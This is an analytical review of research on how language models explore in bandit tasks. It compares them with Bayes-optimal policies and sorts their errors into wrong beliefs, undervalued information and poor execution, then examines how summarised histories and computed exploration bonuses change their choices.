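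The condition that the agent has no reason to prefer one arm matters. When Austin and colleagues labelled the worst arm "Highest" and the best arm "Lowest", Qwen3-32B's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, and OLMo-3.1's reached 1.00 in one story. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was much less affected, with regret of 0.17 to 0.27. An agent that expects labels to be accurate could be Bayesian and still be misled by these, though Austin and colleagues count any influence of the labels as a deviation from reward-driven choice. Austin and colleagues also found that models explore more when all rewards are negative. An agent that expected positive rewards would do the same, because −25 would be worse than it expected. These experiments show that a model's prior can come from the wording of the task and can be badly wrong, but not that the model fails to update it correctly.

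*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) seems to be the only recent study that compares language models with an exactly computed optimal policy. In its task, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. The agent presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked at random, and then names the biased one. The presses earn no reward, so the task measures how well an agent gathers information when it doesn't have to give up reward to do so.

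The optimal policy identifies the right button in 67.8% of games. People and the best model, GPT-5 mini, both did so in about 61%. To measure how much accuracy each player lost through its choice of which buttons to press, Guiomar and colleagues replaced its final answer with the one most likely to be correct given the results it had seen. By this measure, every model chose its presses worse than people did. Extended reasoning reduced this loss by only 3.0 percentage points on average, though it helped much more with the final answer.

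These results are clear evidence that recent models gather information suboptimally, but they don't show that the models explore too little in the usual sense. The optimal policy in this task is to keep pressing whichever available button is currently most likely to be the biased one, and an agent that spreads its presses more widely does worse.

A similar baseline could be computed for ordinary bandits. Mikulik and colleagues precomputed Gittins indices for their discounted bandits, which takes only polynomial time, and the exact recursion is feasible for two buttons and 100 rounds. If the prompt stated the prior and the optimal policy played the same bandits as the model, the difference between the two suffix failure rates would show how much of the model's lock-in is a mistake.

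## Do the failures come from wrong beliefs, from undervalued information or from poor execution?

Comparing a model with the optimal policy would show how many of its choices are mistakes, but not what causes them. A Bayes-optimal agent has to do three things in each round:

1. form beliefs about the arms from its prior and the results so far,
2. work out what each pull is worth, including what it could teach,
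3. choose the arm with the highest value.

A fault in any of these steps can lead to the same choice. In the running example with two rounds to go, trying the unknown arm first is worth 1.108 and taking the known arm twice is worth 1.10. An agent may still take the known arm because its beliefs are wrong. If it expects a success to raise its estimate of the unknown arm from 0.50 to only 0.55, instead of 0.67, exploring seems to be worth just 1.05. Or its beliefs may be correct, but it compares only the immediate rewards, 0.50 and 0.55. Or it may make the full comparison correctly and then name the wrong arm. Better arithmetic on past results would help only with the first of these faults.

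Researchers have found all three problems in older models. Recent reasoning models form beliefs well in simple bandits, and their clearest remaining weakness is that they undervalue information.

### Are the predictions Bayesian?

Researchers can test a model's beliefs without letting it choose anything, by showing it a series of results and studying what it predicts next. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, based their test on the martingale property. If an agent believes that all results $Z_1, Z_2, \dots$ come from one fixed but unknown process, then after $n$ results its forecast for the next one must equal its forecast for any later one:

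$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n)=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n)\quad\text{for every } k\ge 1.$$

For an arm with a uniform prior and $s$ successes in $n$ pulls, the forecast is $p=(s+1)/(n+2)$. One more pull will change it to $(s+2)/(n+3)$ with probability $p$ and to $(s+1)/(n+3)$ otherwise. The average of the two is

$$p\cdot\frac{s+2}{n+3}+(1-p)\cdot\frac{s+1}{n+3}=\frac{s+1+p}{n+3}=p.$$

A Bayesian agent can't expect its forecast to move in a particular direction, because it would then already have reason to move it. If the agent imagines the next twenty results and updates on them, its forecast should on average end up where it started. When a model's forecast drifts instead, Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination", because the model has changed its prediction without receiving any new data.

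Each model received 50 results from a process that succeeds with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and generated many continuations of 25 or 100 further results. The continuations were then checked for two properties expected of a Bayesian. The average result should be the same early and late in the continuations. A generated success should also make success more likely by the same amount on the next result as on much later ones, because a Bayesian treats each success as evidence about the same fixed probability.

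With 25 generated results, most models stayed within the range that a Bayesian reference model produced, and GPT-4 was the main exception. With 100 results, models fell outside the range more often. In a version with normally distributed numbers, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed in a version that described patients' symptoms and illnesses in words.

A third check measured how fast the models' uncertainty shrinks. For a Bayesian, the spread of the estimates should halve when the data quadruples. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B came close to this. The uncertainty of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few results. An agent that is overconfident after a few pulls will stop exploring too soon. This is consistent with GPT-3.5's many suffix failures in the button task, although nobody has shown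 that overconfidence causes them.

The test largely avoids the problem that a strange enough prior can justify any behaviour. After 50 results, replacing the reference model's uniform prior with Beta(1,11), which has a mean of 0.08, changes the accepted range by only about 0.0001. But a model whose prior allowed for the process changing over time could fail the checks and still be Bayesian.

Small errors also add up over a long continuation, as Falck and colleagues point out. A model with a 1% chance of going off track at each step will do so in 22% of continuations of 25 results and 63% of continuations of 100. So a model can fail on long continuations and still forecast the next pull well. Nor does passing the test show that a model learns well. An agent that gives a success a probability of 0.5 whatever it has seen passes the first two checks, yet it would see no value in exploring.

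Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. That seems right for exact Bayesian inference, but most of the models came close on short sequences of simple successes and failures. GPT-3 also did better than its successors GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest the cause may be instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. That explanation would fit the theory that training on prediction alone pushes a network towards Bayesian forecasts.

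Another way to study a model's beliefs is to ask for them. Ilanyan and Jain did this in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, using Llama-3.1-70B in two-player poker, where an opponent's bets are evidence about their cards. Over 1,084 answers, the model's stated beliefs were closer to the odds from the cards alone than to the odds after a Bayesian update on the bets. The two distances differed by only 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a model's stated beliefs may not be the ones that drive its choices.

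### Learning more from good news than from bad

For a Bernoulli arm with a uniform prior, Bayes' rule can also be written as

$$\text{new estimate}=\text{old estimate}+\frac{1}{n+3}\,(r-\text{old estimate}),$$

where $r$ is the latest reward and $n$ is the number of earlier pulls. The fraction is the learning rate. It is the same for successes and failures, and it falls as the agent gains experience.

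Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, tested whether language models learn equally from good and bad results. In their first task, Claude 1.2 visited four casinos 24 times each and chose between two slot machines on every visit. The researchers fitted its choices with a learning model that has one constant learning rate for results above the current estimate and another for results below it. Over 50 runs, the first rate averaged 0.86 and the second 0.08. They found the same kind of asymmetry in seven other models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and several versions of Llama 2. People also show it, but less strongly.

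Taken literally, these learning rates would make an agent very slow to abandon an arm that succeeded early. Starting from an estimate of 0.5, one success raises the estimate to 0.93, and it then takes eight failures in a row to bring it below 0.5. After the same success, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would return to exactly 0.5 after a single failure.

In one further experiment, the prompt also reported what the machine the model had not chosen would have paid, and the model learned more from bad news than from good news about that machine. Learning more from good news about the chosen machine and from bad news about the other both favour the choice the model has already made, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In another experiment, the prompt described some plays as someone else's. The asymmetry disappeared for those plays, and a single learning rate was enough to explain how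 the model used them.

Schubert and colleagues argue that the asymmetry is rational in these tasks, although it looks like a plain error. They found the same three patterns in small transformers trained to maximize total reward in tasks of this kind, with payout probabilities drawn from a uniform distribution. According to the theory of meta-learning, such networks should come close to the Bayes-optimal policy, and they earned more than both Claude and people.

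An agent whose ideal learning rate is symmetric can look asymmetric. This may be because the fitted model assumes constant rates, whereas a Bayesian's rate falls from 1/3 before the first pull to 1/13 after ten. By then, a failure hardly changes the estimate for an arm with a good record, so the agent keeps choosing it. A model with constant rates can reproduce this behavior by giving less weight to failures. Schubert and colleagues warn that some other process could produce the learning rates they inferred.

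The direction of the asymmetry is therefore not evidence of a faulty belief, but its size could be, since the trained transformers earned more than Claude did. Schubert and colleagues leave open whether language models also learn asymmetrically in tasks where doing so reduces their reward.

### When is a label a good reason?

Austin and colleagues gave the arms in *Semantic Bandits* labels such as "Highest" and "Lowest", which raises a similar question. A Bayesian should use all its evidence, and labels are usually informative. A farmer who gave "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert" equal chances of a good harvest would be ignoring useful evidence.

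The results for Qwen3-32B show how often the labels would have to be right for its trust in them to pay off. In the version that openly describes a bandit, its regret was 0.00 with accurate rank labels, 0.79 with reversed ones and 0.16 with random strings. If a share $f$ of all tasks have accurate labels and the rest have reversed ones, its regret is lower with rank labels than with random strings when

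$$0.79\,(1-f)<0.16,$$

which means that $f$ must be above about 80%. That could well be true of labels in ordinary text.

The models can still be making a mistake, because checking a label takes only one pull. Suppose an agent is playing the arm labelled "Highest" and believes the labels are right with probability $q$ and reversed with probability $1-q$. One pull of "Lowest" loses some reward $d$ if the labels are right, but if they are reversed, switching gains $d$ in each of the $N$ remaining rounds. The agent should therefore check when $(1-q)N>q$. With 20 rounds left, it should check unless it is more than 95% sure of the labels. OLMo-3.1 32B had a regret of 1.00 with reversed rank labels in the clothing story, so it chose the worst arm every time. This would be optimal only if the agent were nearly certain that the labels were right.

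An agent with a legitimate prior about the action labels should also trust them much less after a warning that they may be misleading. When Austin and colleagues added this warning to the prompt, exploration tended to increase only slightly, and the size of the effect varied widely between models and tasks. When the prompt also told the models to explore, they tried far more arms, but they were then following an instruction instead of deciding for themselves whether to explore.

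In another experiment, Austin and colleagues made the model choose the arm with the most attractive label first, gave it a reward between −2 and 2, and recorded whether it then switched. OLMo and Qwen3 were much more likely to switch after a negative reward, while the size of the reward had no clear effect. An agent that expected the other arms to give rewards of about 0 would also switch after a negative reward. With many rounds left, though, it should often switch after a small positive reward too, because finding a better arm would increase its rewards for the rest of the task. The models could therefore have had a reasonable belief about the scale of rewards but undervalued information, though 20 runs per setting are too few to tell.

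The same kind of prior knowledge can make exploration much more efficient. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) gave language models a list of 1,682 films and had them pick a few to recommend. They then ran UCB for 1,000 rounds on a bandit with only those films as arms and rewards based on one user's ratings, and repeated this for 943 users. With ten films, the average total reward was 672 for Qwen-2.5's selection and 735 for Mistral-7B's, compared with 570 for a random selection. The language models contributed only prior knowledge, since UCB did all the learning from rewards.

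### Finding the best arm in the data

Harris and Slivkins also isolated the opposite skill, picking the best arm from results already in the prompt. They generated a list of past rewards for five arms and asked for the arm with the highest average. This task requires no exploration, so a wrong answer means the model misread the evidence.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, especially when the list was long or the two best averages were close. GPT-5-nano did better, and GPT-5-mini was right every time. GPT-4's failures may partly explain why it chose a button with the highest average in only 52% of rounds in the button task. If it couldn't find that button in a list of past rounds, some of its choices that looked like exploration were errors.

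GPT-5-mini got its perfect score on a task in which two numbers per arm contain everything relevant. Harris and Slivkins also tested contextual bandits, where each round comes with a context, such as information about a user, and the best arm depends on it. In their numerical version, the context was a list of $d$ numbers and each arm's average reward was a linear function of them. The model saw past contexts and rewards and had to choose an arm for a new context.

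With two arms and two numbers, the GPT-5 models generally beat GPT-4 models of similar size. All models got worse as the problem grew. With five arms and five numbers, GPT-4o chose the right arm in about 60% of cases even with the best of several condensed histories, and did considerably worse without one. A simple linear regression was clearly better, but the comparison favours it because the rewards were linear.

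A further test removed that advantage. Its contexts were objects in a room, the arms were actions such as eating the food or leaving, and the rewards weren't linear. Linear regression still chose the best action about 70% of the time, and every version of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 did worse.

Letting a model write and run code helped in the small linear task, where GPT-4 with this tool did better than GPT-5.2 without it. It also raised the cost of the GPT-4 experiment from a few dollars to about $70 and the time from under five minutes to over six hours. In the task with objects in a room, GPT-4o with the tool did worst of all the versions. Harris and Slivkins suggest that a model has to choose a suitable method as well as carry it out, and that this is harder when rewards aren't linear.

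These results show that current models can keep track of a few independent arms but still draw poor conclusions from data when they have to estimate how rewards depend on a context.

### Directed and random exploration

An agent may choose an arm that looks worse because it wants to learn about that arm, which is called directed exploration, or simply because its choices vary, which is called random exploration. One choice can't show which it was. Over many choices, researchers can separate the two by fitting a formula for the probability of choosing each arm. The fullest version that Zhang and colleagues used is

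$$P(a)=\frac{\exp\{\beta\,[\,Q_a+\varphi S_a+\rho L_a]\}}{\sum_b\exp\{\beta\,[\,Q_b+\varphi S_b+\rho L_b]\}}.$$

$Q_a$ is the estimated average reward of arm $a$, $S_a$ is the standard deviation of that estimate, and $L_a$ is 1 if the agent chose arm $a$ in the last round and 0 otherwise. The three fitted numbers describe the agent:

- $\beta$ measures how consistently it picks the arm with the highest total in brackets. A low value means a lot of random exploration.
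- $\varphi$ is a bonus for uncertainty. A positive value means directed exploration.
- $\rho$ is the tendency to repeat the last choice, whatever it paid.

For two arms, Zhang and colleagues also used

$$P(\text{arm 1})=\Phi\!\left(w_1V+w_2R+w_3\frac{V}{U}\right),$$

where $V=Q_1-Q_2$, $R=S_1-S_2$, $U=\sqrt{S_1^2+S_2^2}$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The weight $w_2$ measures directed exploration, and $w_3$ measures random exploration that fades as the agent becomes more certain. Posterior sampling with normal posteriors is the special case $w_3=1$ and $w_1=w_2=0$. The difference between its two draws has mean $V$ and standard deviation $U$, so it is positive with probability $\Phi(V/U)$.

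In the ten-round task with two arms, the models that answered without extended reasoning showed about as much random exploration as people, but less directed exploration and less repetition. Reasoning increased directed exploration, bringing Gemini close to the human level and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 above it. It also raised $w_3$, so the models' randomness depended more on uncertainty. No language model consistently resembled UCB, posterior sampling or epsilon-greedy.

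An agent that explores more like people isn't necessarily closer to optimal, because the optimal uncertainty bonus depends on how many rounds are left. For the unknown arm in the running example, whose payout probability has a prior standard deviation of 0.289, the break-even payments correspond to a $\varphi$ of 0 with one round left, about 0.19 with two and about 0.31 with three. A single $\varphi$ fitted to all ten rounds averages over this change, so it can't show whether o3-mini explores too much or people explore too little.

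The task with four drifting arms gives a clearer result. Zhang and colleagues estimated a negative bonus $\varphi$ for every language model. Reasoning brought it closer to zero but never above it. A negative bonus means that when two arms have the same estimated reward, the model prefers the one it is more certain about. For an agent that maximises expected reward, information can't have negative value, because the agent can ignore it. In a drifting bandit, such an agent also has reason to recheck arms it hasn't tried for a while.

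To calculate $Q_a$ and $S_a$ for these estimates, however, Zhang and colleagues assumed that each agent updates like a Bayesian who knows that the arms drift. Such an agent becomes more uncertain about an arm while it plays the others. A model that treated the rewards as fixed wouldn't. If it then kept choosing a familiar arm, its wrong belief about drift could show up in the estimates as a dislike of uncertainty.

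Some evidence suggests that wrong beliefs contribute to the failures. The models chose the arm with the highest average reward most often around round 50 and less often after that. UCB showed the same pattern, while people's rate stayed fairly stable. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as overcommitment by agents that assume rewards are fixed and adjust only after enough evidence of change. The published version of their paper keeps the main conclusions that enabling thinking makes the models more like people and that the models still adapt less well than people when rewards change.

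### Tests that vary the horizon

A better test of the value of information is to keep the evidence the same and change only the number of rounds left. In psychology, a standard version is the Horizon task, where the experimenter fixes the player's first four choices between two arms. The player sees either three results from one arm and one from the other, or two from each, and then gets either one free choice or six. People choose the less familiar arm more often, and choose more randomly, on the first of six free choices than when they have only one.

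Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave this task to GPT-3 in 2023 and found no signs of directed exploration. Zhang and colleagues consider their own results for models without reasoning consistent with this. But GPT-3 is far too old to represent current models, and there seems to be no published result on this task for a recent reasoning model.

Other experiments vary the number of rounds but can't replace this test. The 100-round and 500-round versions of the button task show how often GPT-4 locks in, but not how it would choose from the same history with more or fewer rounds left. The games that Guiomar and colleagues used vary in length, but the optimal rule for what to press is always the same, so an agent would lose nothing by ignoring the number of rounds left.

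The Horizon task could also separate the three steps if the experimenter asked the model, before each choice, to estimate each arm's payoff, say how uncertain it is, and say which arm it intends to choose and why. If the estimates are right but the intended choice doesn't change with the horizon, the model is misjudging the value of information. If the intended choice changes correctly but the actual choice doesn't, the failure is in execution.

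### Knowing the rule and not following it

The most direct evidence on execution comes from *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), in which Thomas Schmied and colleagues instructed the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 to play a bandit using UCB and to write out its calculations before choosing. The calculations were correct 87% of the time. But even when they were correct, the model chose the arm UCB selects only 21% of the time and made the greedy choice 58% of the time.

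Together, these figures mean that the model both worked out the rule correctly and followed it in about 18% of cases. UCB isn't the Bayes-optimal policy, so some of the greedy choices may have been good. They were still errors, because the model was told to follow UCB and had already calculated what UCB required. Neither a wrong belief nor undervalued information explains why it then chose something else.

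Schmied and colleagues also describe a simpler execution fault, frequency bias. The smallest Gemma 2 model, with 2 billion parameters, tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its prompt, even if that action had given low rewards. The 27-billion-parameter model was mostly free of this bias but was still greedy. An agent with frequency bias keeps choosing an arm just because it has chosen it often before. This could explain why Llama-3.1 8B seems to have stayed with its first arm throughout 500 rounds, although no one has tested that explanation. Schmied and colleagues then reduced these faults by training the models on their own attempts.

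The gap that LMAct found in tic-tac-toe, with up to 512 complete episodes of expert play in the prompt, is harder to assign to one step. Tic-tac-toe has no hidden payout probabilities, so the failures can't come from wrong beliefs about them or from undervalued information. They also may not be purely failures to follow a known rule, because stating the rule "block your opponent's threats" is easier than finding the threats on a particular board.

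That objection applies less to the UCB experiment, where the model had already applied the rule to the case at hand. But Gemma 2 dates from 2024 and wasn't trained to reason at length before answering. Modern reasoning models write far more text when working out a choice, and nobody appears to have repeated the measurement on one.

### Which step fails in recent models?

In the experiment by Guiomar and colleagues, players press buttons to find the biased one. This is the best evidence on recent models because it measures beliefs separately from the choices that gather information. In the table, the pressing loss is the accuracy a player loses through its choice of presses, and the answering loss is the accuracy it loses by not naming the button that its own evidence makes most likely.

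| Player | Pressing loss | Answering loss |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Models with extended reasoning | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

Reasoning models use evidence well but gather it imperfectly, the opposite of people. Extended reasoning cut the loss from answering by an average of 10.9 points and the loss from pressing by 3.0. For example, without extended reasoning, the buttons GPT-5 pressed had on average about a 25% chance of being the biased one, no better than random. With extended reasoning, that chance rose to 61% by the end of a 15-round game, and the button it named at the end had an 80% chance.

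The high figure for the final answer shows that the model can work out which button is probably biased. That button is also the best one to press, so the wider spread of presses suggests that the model misjudged where the useful information was.

Poor execution is a less likely explanation. Pressing a button and naming one require almost the same output, yet the models were much better at naming the right one. They sometimes tried to press a blocked button, but when Guiomar and colleagues excluded those games, extended reasoning still cut the answering loss by 10.4 points and the pressing loss by only 3.9. The models also didn't write less when pressing. The open model gpt-oss-20b wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for the pressing rounds and 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer.

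The presses earn no reward, so the result doesn't show how the same models would trade information against immediate reward in a bandit. But it agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found for earlier reasoning models in the drifting task, where directed exploration was the part that reasoning didn't raise to the human level.

I therefore think undervaluing information is the most likely source of the mistakes that recent models still make in simple bandits. The evidence for wrong beliefs comes mostly from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 1.2. Models have improved much since then, and GPT-5-mini got a perfect score at identifying the best arm from the data. Misleading labels are the main exception, since they still distorted the choices of models tested in 2026. The evidence for poor execution is strong but limited to older or smaller models. In contextual bandits, the ranking of these causes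 may well be different, because even GPT-5.2 had trouble finding the best action in data it already had, and an agent that can't do that has no sound basis for deciding what to explore.

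## Why does a summarised history help, and where does it stop helping?

The program that runs a language model agent can summarise the past rounds before it prompts the model. In a bandit, the model then doesn't have to do the counting and averaging that GPT-4 did badly from a raw list. But if recent models fail mainly because they undervalue information, a summary can only partly help, because it gives them evidence about the arms without giving them a reason to explore.

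### The same ten rounds in two formats

Suppose an agent has played the first ten of 100 rounds in the button task. A raw history lists every press with its reward, in order: blue 1, green 0, red 1, blue 0, blue 1, yellow 0, red 0, blue 1, purple 0, blue 0. A summary in the format that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used has one line per button:

- blue: pressed 5 times, average reward 0.60
- green: pressed once, average reward 0.00
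- red: pressed twice, average reward 0.50
- yellow: pressed once, average reward 0.00
- purple: pressed once, average reward 0.00

If each button pays out with a fixed probability $\theta$, these ten results have the probability

$$\theta_{\text{blue}}^3(1-\theta_{\text{blue}})^2\cdot(1-\theta_{\text{green}})\cdot\theta_{\text{red}}(1-\theta_{\text{red}})\cdot(1-\theta_{\text{yellow}})\cdot(1-\theta_{\text{purple}}).$$

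The order of the rounds makes no difference to this product. There are 302,400 ways to arrange the ten rounds, and all of them lead to the same posterior. The summary contains everything in the product, since five presses with an average of 0.60 must be three successes and two failures. It is therefore a sufficient statistic. (The prompts round averages to two decimals, which still determines the number of successes exactly for up to 99 presses.)

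The averages alone would not be enough. Green's average is 0.00 after one failed press, and it would still be 0.00 after 20 failures in a row. With a uniform prior, though, its expected payout is 1/3 after one failure and would be 1/22 after 20. To decide how much to explore, the agent also needs the number of rounds left, which it can work out here because the prompt gives the length of the task and the number of rounds played.

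An ideal Bayesian agent that believed the task description would act the same way given the raw list or the summary, so any real difference in play reflects a limit of the model. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that a model may make arithmetic errors when it adds up a long list, or may fail to recognise that it should add it up at all. The summary also draws attention to buttons the agent hasn't pressed by listing them with a count of zero, whereas the raw list omits them. It names each button only once, so a model with frequency bias has no often-repeated name to copy.

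### What the summary did for GPT-4

The most direct comparison comes from the follow-up by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, which used 40 runs of 200 rounds for each format. Both versions of GPT-4's prompt included advice to explore and a reminder to reason step by step.

| Agent | Suffix failures | Minimum arm share | Greedy share | Median reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, raw list | 12% | 0.11 | 75% | 0.65 |
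| GPT-4, summary | 3% | 0.29 | 68% | 0.54 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.12 | 81% | 0.70 |
| Posterior sampling | 0% | 0.23 | 66% | 0.59 |

The drop in suffix failures, which is the result people usually cite, is from about five runs to one. If the format made no difference, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.2 (Fisher's exact test). So this experiment alone doesn't establish that the summary prevents lock-in.

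The change in how GPT-4 spread its presses is larger. The least-pressed button got about 12 presses per run with the summary and between 4 and 5 with the raw list. With the raw list, GPT-4 played much like UCB, except in the runs where it got stuck. With the summary, it switched buttons far more often and looked more like posterior sampling. This extra exploration reduced the median run's earnings by about four payouts over 200 rounds. However, the median doesn't reflect the stuck raw-list runs, which fall further behind the longer the task lasts.

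Reweighting the history also seems to help. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report that Chanwoo Park and colleagues got both GPT-4 and GPT-4o to succeed at the same five-button task over 100 rounds. Their prompt asked for reasoning and a set of probabilities, and divided each observed loss by the probability with which the agent had chosen that button. Without this reweighting, GPT-4 spread its choices too evenly and GPT-4o had suffix failures.

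### A summary without a reason to explore

In the main experiment, GPT-4 also got the summary without the other two aids. Results for five of the prompts, each run ten times for 100 rounds at temperature 0, show how much combining the summary with the other aids matters.

| Prompt | Suffix failures | Greedy share |
|---|---|---|
| Raw list, neutral wording | 50% | 52% |
| Summary, neutral wording | 60% | 99% |
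| Raw list, advice to explore | 70% | 59% |
| Summary, advice to explore, one request to reason | 30% | 93% |
| The same, with a reminder to reason at the end | 0% | 69% |

Ten runs are too few to rank the failure rates, but the greedy shares come from 1,000 choices per prompt. The summary alone almost doubled the greedy share. GPT-4 could now find the button with the highest average, and it pressed that button nearly every time. Its suffix failure rate was therefore similar to a greedy agent's.

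The same thing happened to the weaker models. At temperature 0, GPT-3.5 had suffix failures in 85% of runs with each of the four summary prompts, and in 30% to 80% of runs with the matching raw lists. It did worse with the summaries, although they were better evidence, because the random-looking choices it made from a raw list brought it back to other buttons now and then.

The shorter test confirms that the format itself has this effect, wherever the history came from. The agent made a single choice from a 30-round history, and its own earlier choices couldn't affect the evidence it received. With neutral wording and no reasoning, GPT-3.5 chose the button with the best average in 34% to 50% of cases when given the raw list and 82% to 94% when given the summary.

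In the ten-round example, blue has the highest average, so a greedy agent presses it. But under a uniform prior, green, yellow and purple each have a 21% chance of being better than blue, and the agent has 90 rounds left in which to benefit from finding out. The summary contains the facts needed for this calculation, but the model has to identify them as relevant and make the comparison. The last two rows of the table suggest that GPT-4 did this in its written reasoning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that a single request at the start didn't reliably get GPT-4 to reason, but the reminder at the end did.

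A summarised history isn't enough for newer small models to explore well either. Gurjar and colleagues found suffix failures in 90% of runs of Llama-3.1 8B, even though their prompt listed the count and average for every button.

Counts and averages don't settle the choice, even for a model that knows how to explore. *When Greedy Wins* prints an answer from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on bandits. The prompt gave the record of five arms, and the model wrote out the UCB formula. The arm with the highest average had 1.723 after ten pulls, and another had 0.995 after two. The formula favours the first arm if the constant scaling the exploration bonus is 1, but the second if the constant is above about 1.07. A Bayes-optimal agent would decide such a close case by the number of rounds left, which the prompt didn't give.

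### Exploration bonuses in the prompt

A program can go further and calculate what an arm's uncertainty is worth. Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLVE*, tested this on BanditBench, their collection of bandit tasks written as text. It has 16 tasks without contexts, which combine

- 5 or 20 arms,
- Bernoulli or normally distributed rewards,
- an easy or a hard version,
- arms with meaningless names, such as "Video AA", or with descriptive ones, such as "Supreme Sylvan Sandals".

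The models were two small Gemma models and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, with 30 runs per task. Each model got a raw list, a summary with counts and averages, or a summary that also gave each arm's "exploitation value" (its average reward) and UCB exploration bonus.

Nie and colleagues score each agent by its win rate. They compare its total reward with that of every other combination of model and method on every task, and count a win only if the difference is statistically significant. The win rate therefore depends on which other combinations are included, and a difference that isn't significant counts the same as a loss.

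| History in the prompt | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw list | 7.6% | 10.5% | 27.7% | 45.5% |
| Summary | 10.5% | 5.3% | 34.8% | 60.0% |
| Summary with bonuses | 4.9% | 4.1% | 32.2% | 59.6% |

UCB itself had a win rate of 90.6%. The summary helped the two larger models, in line with the results for GPT-4, but adding the bonuses didn't help further on average. This is surprising, because a model that added the two numbers for each arm and picked the highest total would have played exactly like UCB. The printed prompts include advice to balance exploration and exploitation but no instruction to add the numbers, so the models may not have understood what the bonus was for. They also seem to have had little opportunity to work it out, because the printed prompts call only for the name of an arm, and the raw-list versions prohibit any explanation.

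Flash's average combines opposite effects at the two task sizes. Going from the raw list to the bonuses lowered its win rate from 33.6% to 26.6% with 5 arms but raised it from 21.9% to 37.9% with 20. Pro improved at both sizes. Nie and colleagues suggest that computed support matters most when there are many actions, which makes sense because a model then has more totals to track.

The win rates also overstate how well the larger models did. Over 1,000 rounds of the Bernoulli tasks, UCB chose the best arm 65% of the time. Pro chose it about 24% of the time with either form of summary, and Flash 11% with the plain summary. If these figures weight the 5-armed and 20-armed tasks equally, random choice would score 12.5%.

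Flash hardly explored. Pro explored widely at first, and after 100 rounds its minimum arm share was 0.79, close to UCB's 0.82. But with the plain summary, Pro's least-tried arm had already received about 95% of the pulls it would ever get by round 250, compared with 79% for UCB, which kept returning to that arm. Pro seems to have explored only in an opening phase, and to have stopped before it had found the best arm. A Bayes-optimal agent also explores less over time, but with 750 rounds left it would have good reason to keep testing arms that could still be best.

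### Many arms and changing contexts

Counts and averages are sufficient for a Bernoulli bandit with any number of arms, but they stop being a useful summary when there are too many arms to play each more than a few times. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that averaging condenses very little in that case. With 1,000 arms and 200 rounds, at least 800 lines of the summary would show zero plays. A more useful summary would describe what similar arms have in common, so that a result for one arm gives information about others, but this requires a model of which arms are similar.

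Plain averages also fail in contextual bandits. If a film service recommends a war film to one user and a comedy to the next, the average rating of each film over all users won't show who likes what. Suppose the expected reward of arm $a$ is a weighted sum of $d$ numbers that describe the user. If the noise is normally distributed with a known size, the sufficient statistic for the arm is

$$A_a=\sum_t x_tx_t^{\top},\qquad b_a=\sum_t r_tx_t,$$

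where the sums run over the rounds in which the agent chose the arm, $x_t$ is the list of numbers for that round's user and $r_t$ is the reward. $A_a$ records which kinds of user the agent has tried the arm on, and so plays the part of the count. With five numbers per user this takes 20 values per arm, or 600 for 30 films. Nie and colleagues didn't give such statistics to their models because they are much harder for a language model to interpret than counts and averages.

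They had a program do the regression instead. For each film and the current user, it calculated an expected rating and a bonus,

$$x^{\top}\hat\theta_a+\alpha\sqrt{x^{\top}(A_a+I)^{-1}x},$$

where $\hat\theta_a$ holds the estimated weights, $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus and $I$ is the identity matrix. This is LinUCB, the version of UCB for linear rewards. The bonus is large for users unlike those on whom the agent has tried the film. In tasks with 10 and 30 films and 200 rounds, these two numbers raised Flash's win rate from 0% to 46.4% and Pro's from 7.1% to 64.3%, while LinUCB had 96.4%. The gains are far larger than in ordinary bandits, but the program had done nearly all of the statistical work. Nie and colleagues had also constructed the ratings to be linear, so the program's assumptions were correct. Where they are wrong, the prompt would contain precise but misleading numbers.

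Harris and Slivkins tried three condensed histories that don't assume linear rewards. One keeps only the past rounds whose contexts are most similar to the current one. Another sorts past contexts into clusters and reports the average reward of each arm in each cluster. The third reports only the clusters nearest to the current context. They tested these with two arms, two numbers per context and 4,000 past rounds, which were too many for any of their models to read in full. With each condensed history, GPT-4 chose the right arm in about 80% to 90% of cases when it answered without reasoning.

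In the larger task, with five arms and five numbers per context, GPT-4o did best when given the nearest clusters, choosing correctly about 60% of the time. It was right about half the time with the nearest rounds and did little better than random guessing with all the clusters. A likely reason is that clusters become too coarse as contexts include more numbers. Splitting each number's range in half takes 4 clusters for two numbers and 32 for five, and a coarse cluster mixes contexts in which different arms are best. The summaries that worked better were tailored to the current choice, so the program had to build a new one every round.

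These summaries would be less suitable for exploration. Harris and Slivkins presented each cluster average as if it were a single past round, without saying how many rounds it stood for, so an agent deciding what to explore couldn't tell an average of 400 rounds from a single lucky result. The omission is harmless if the model only has to name the best arm now.

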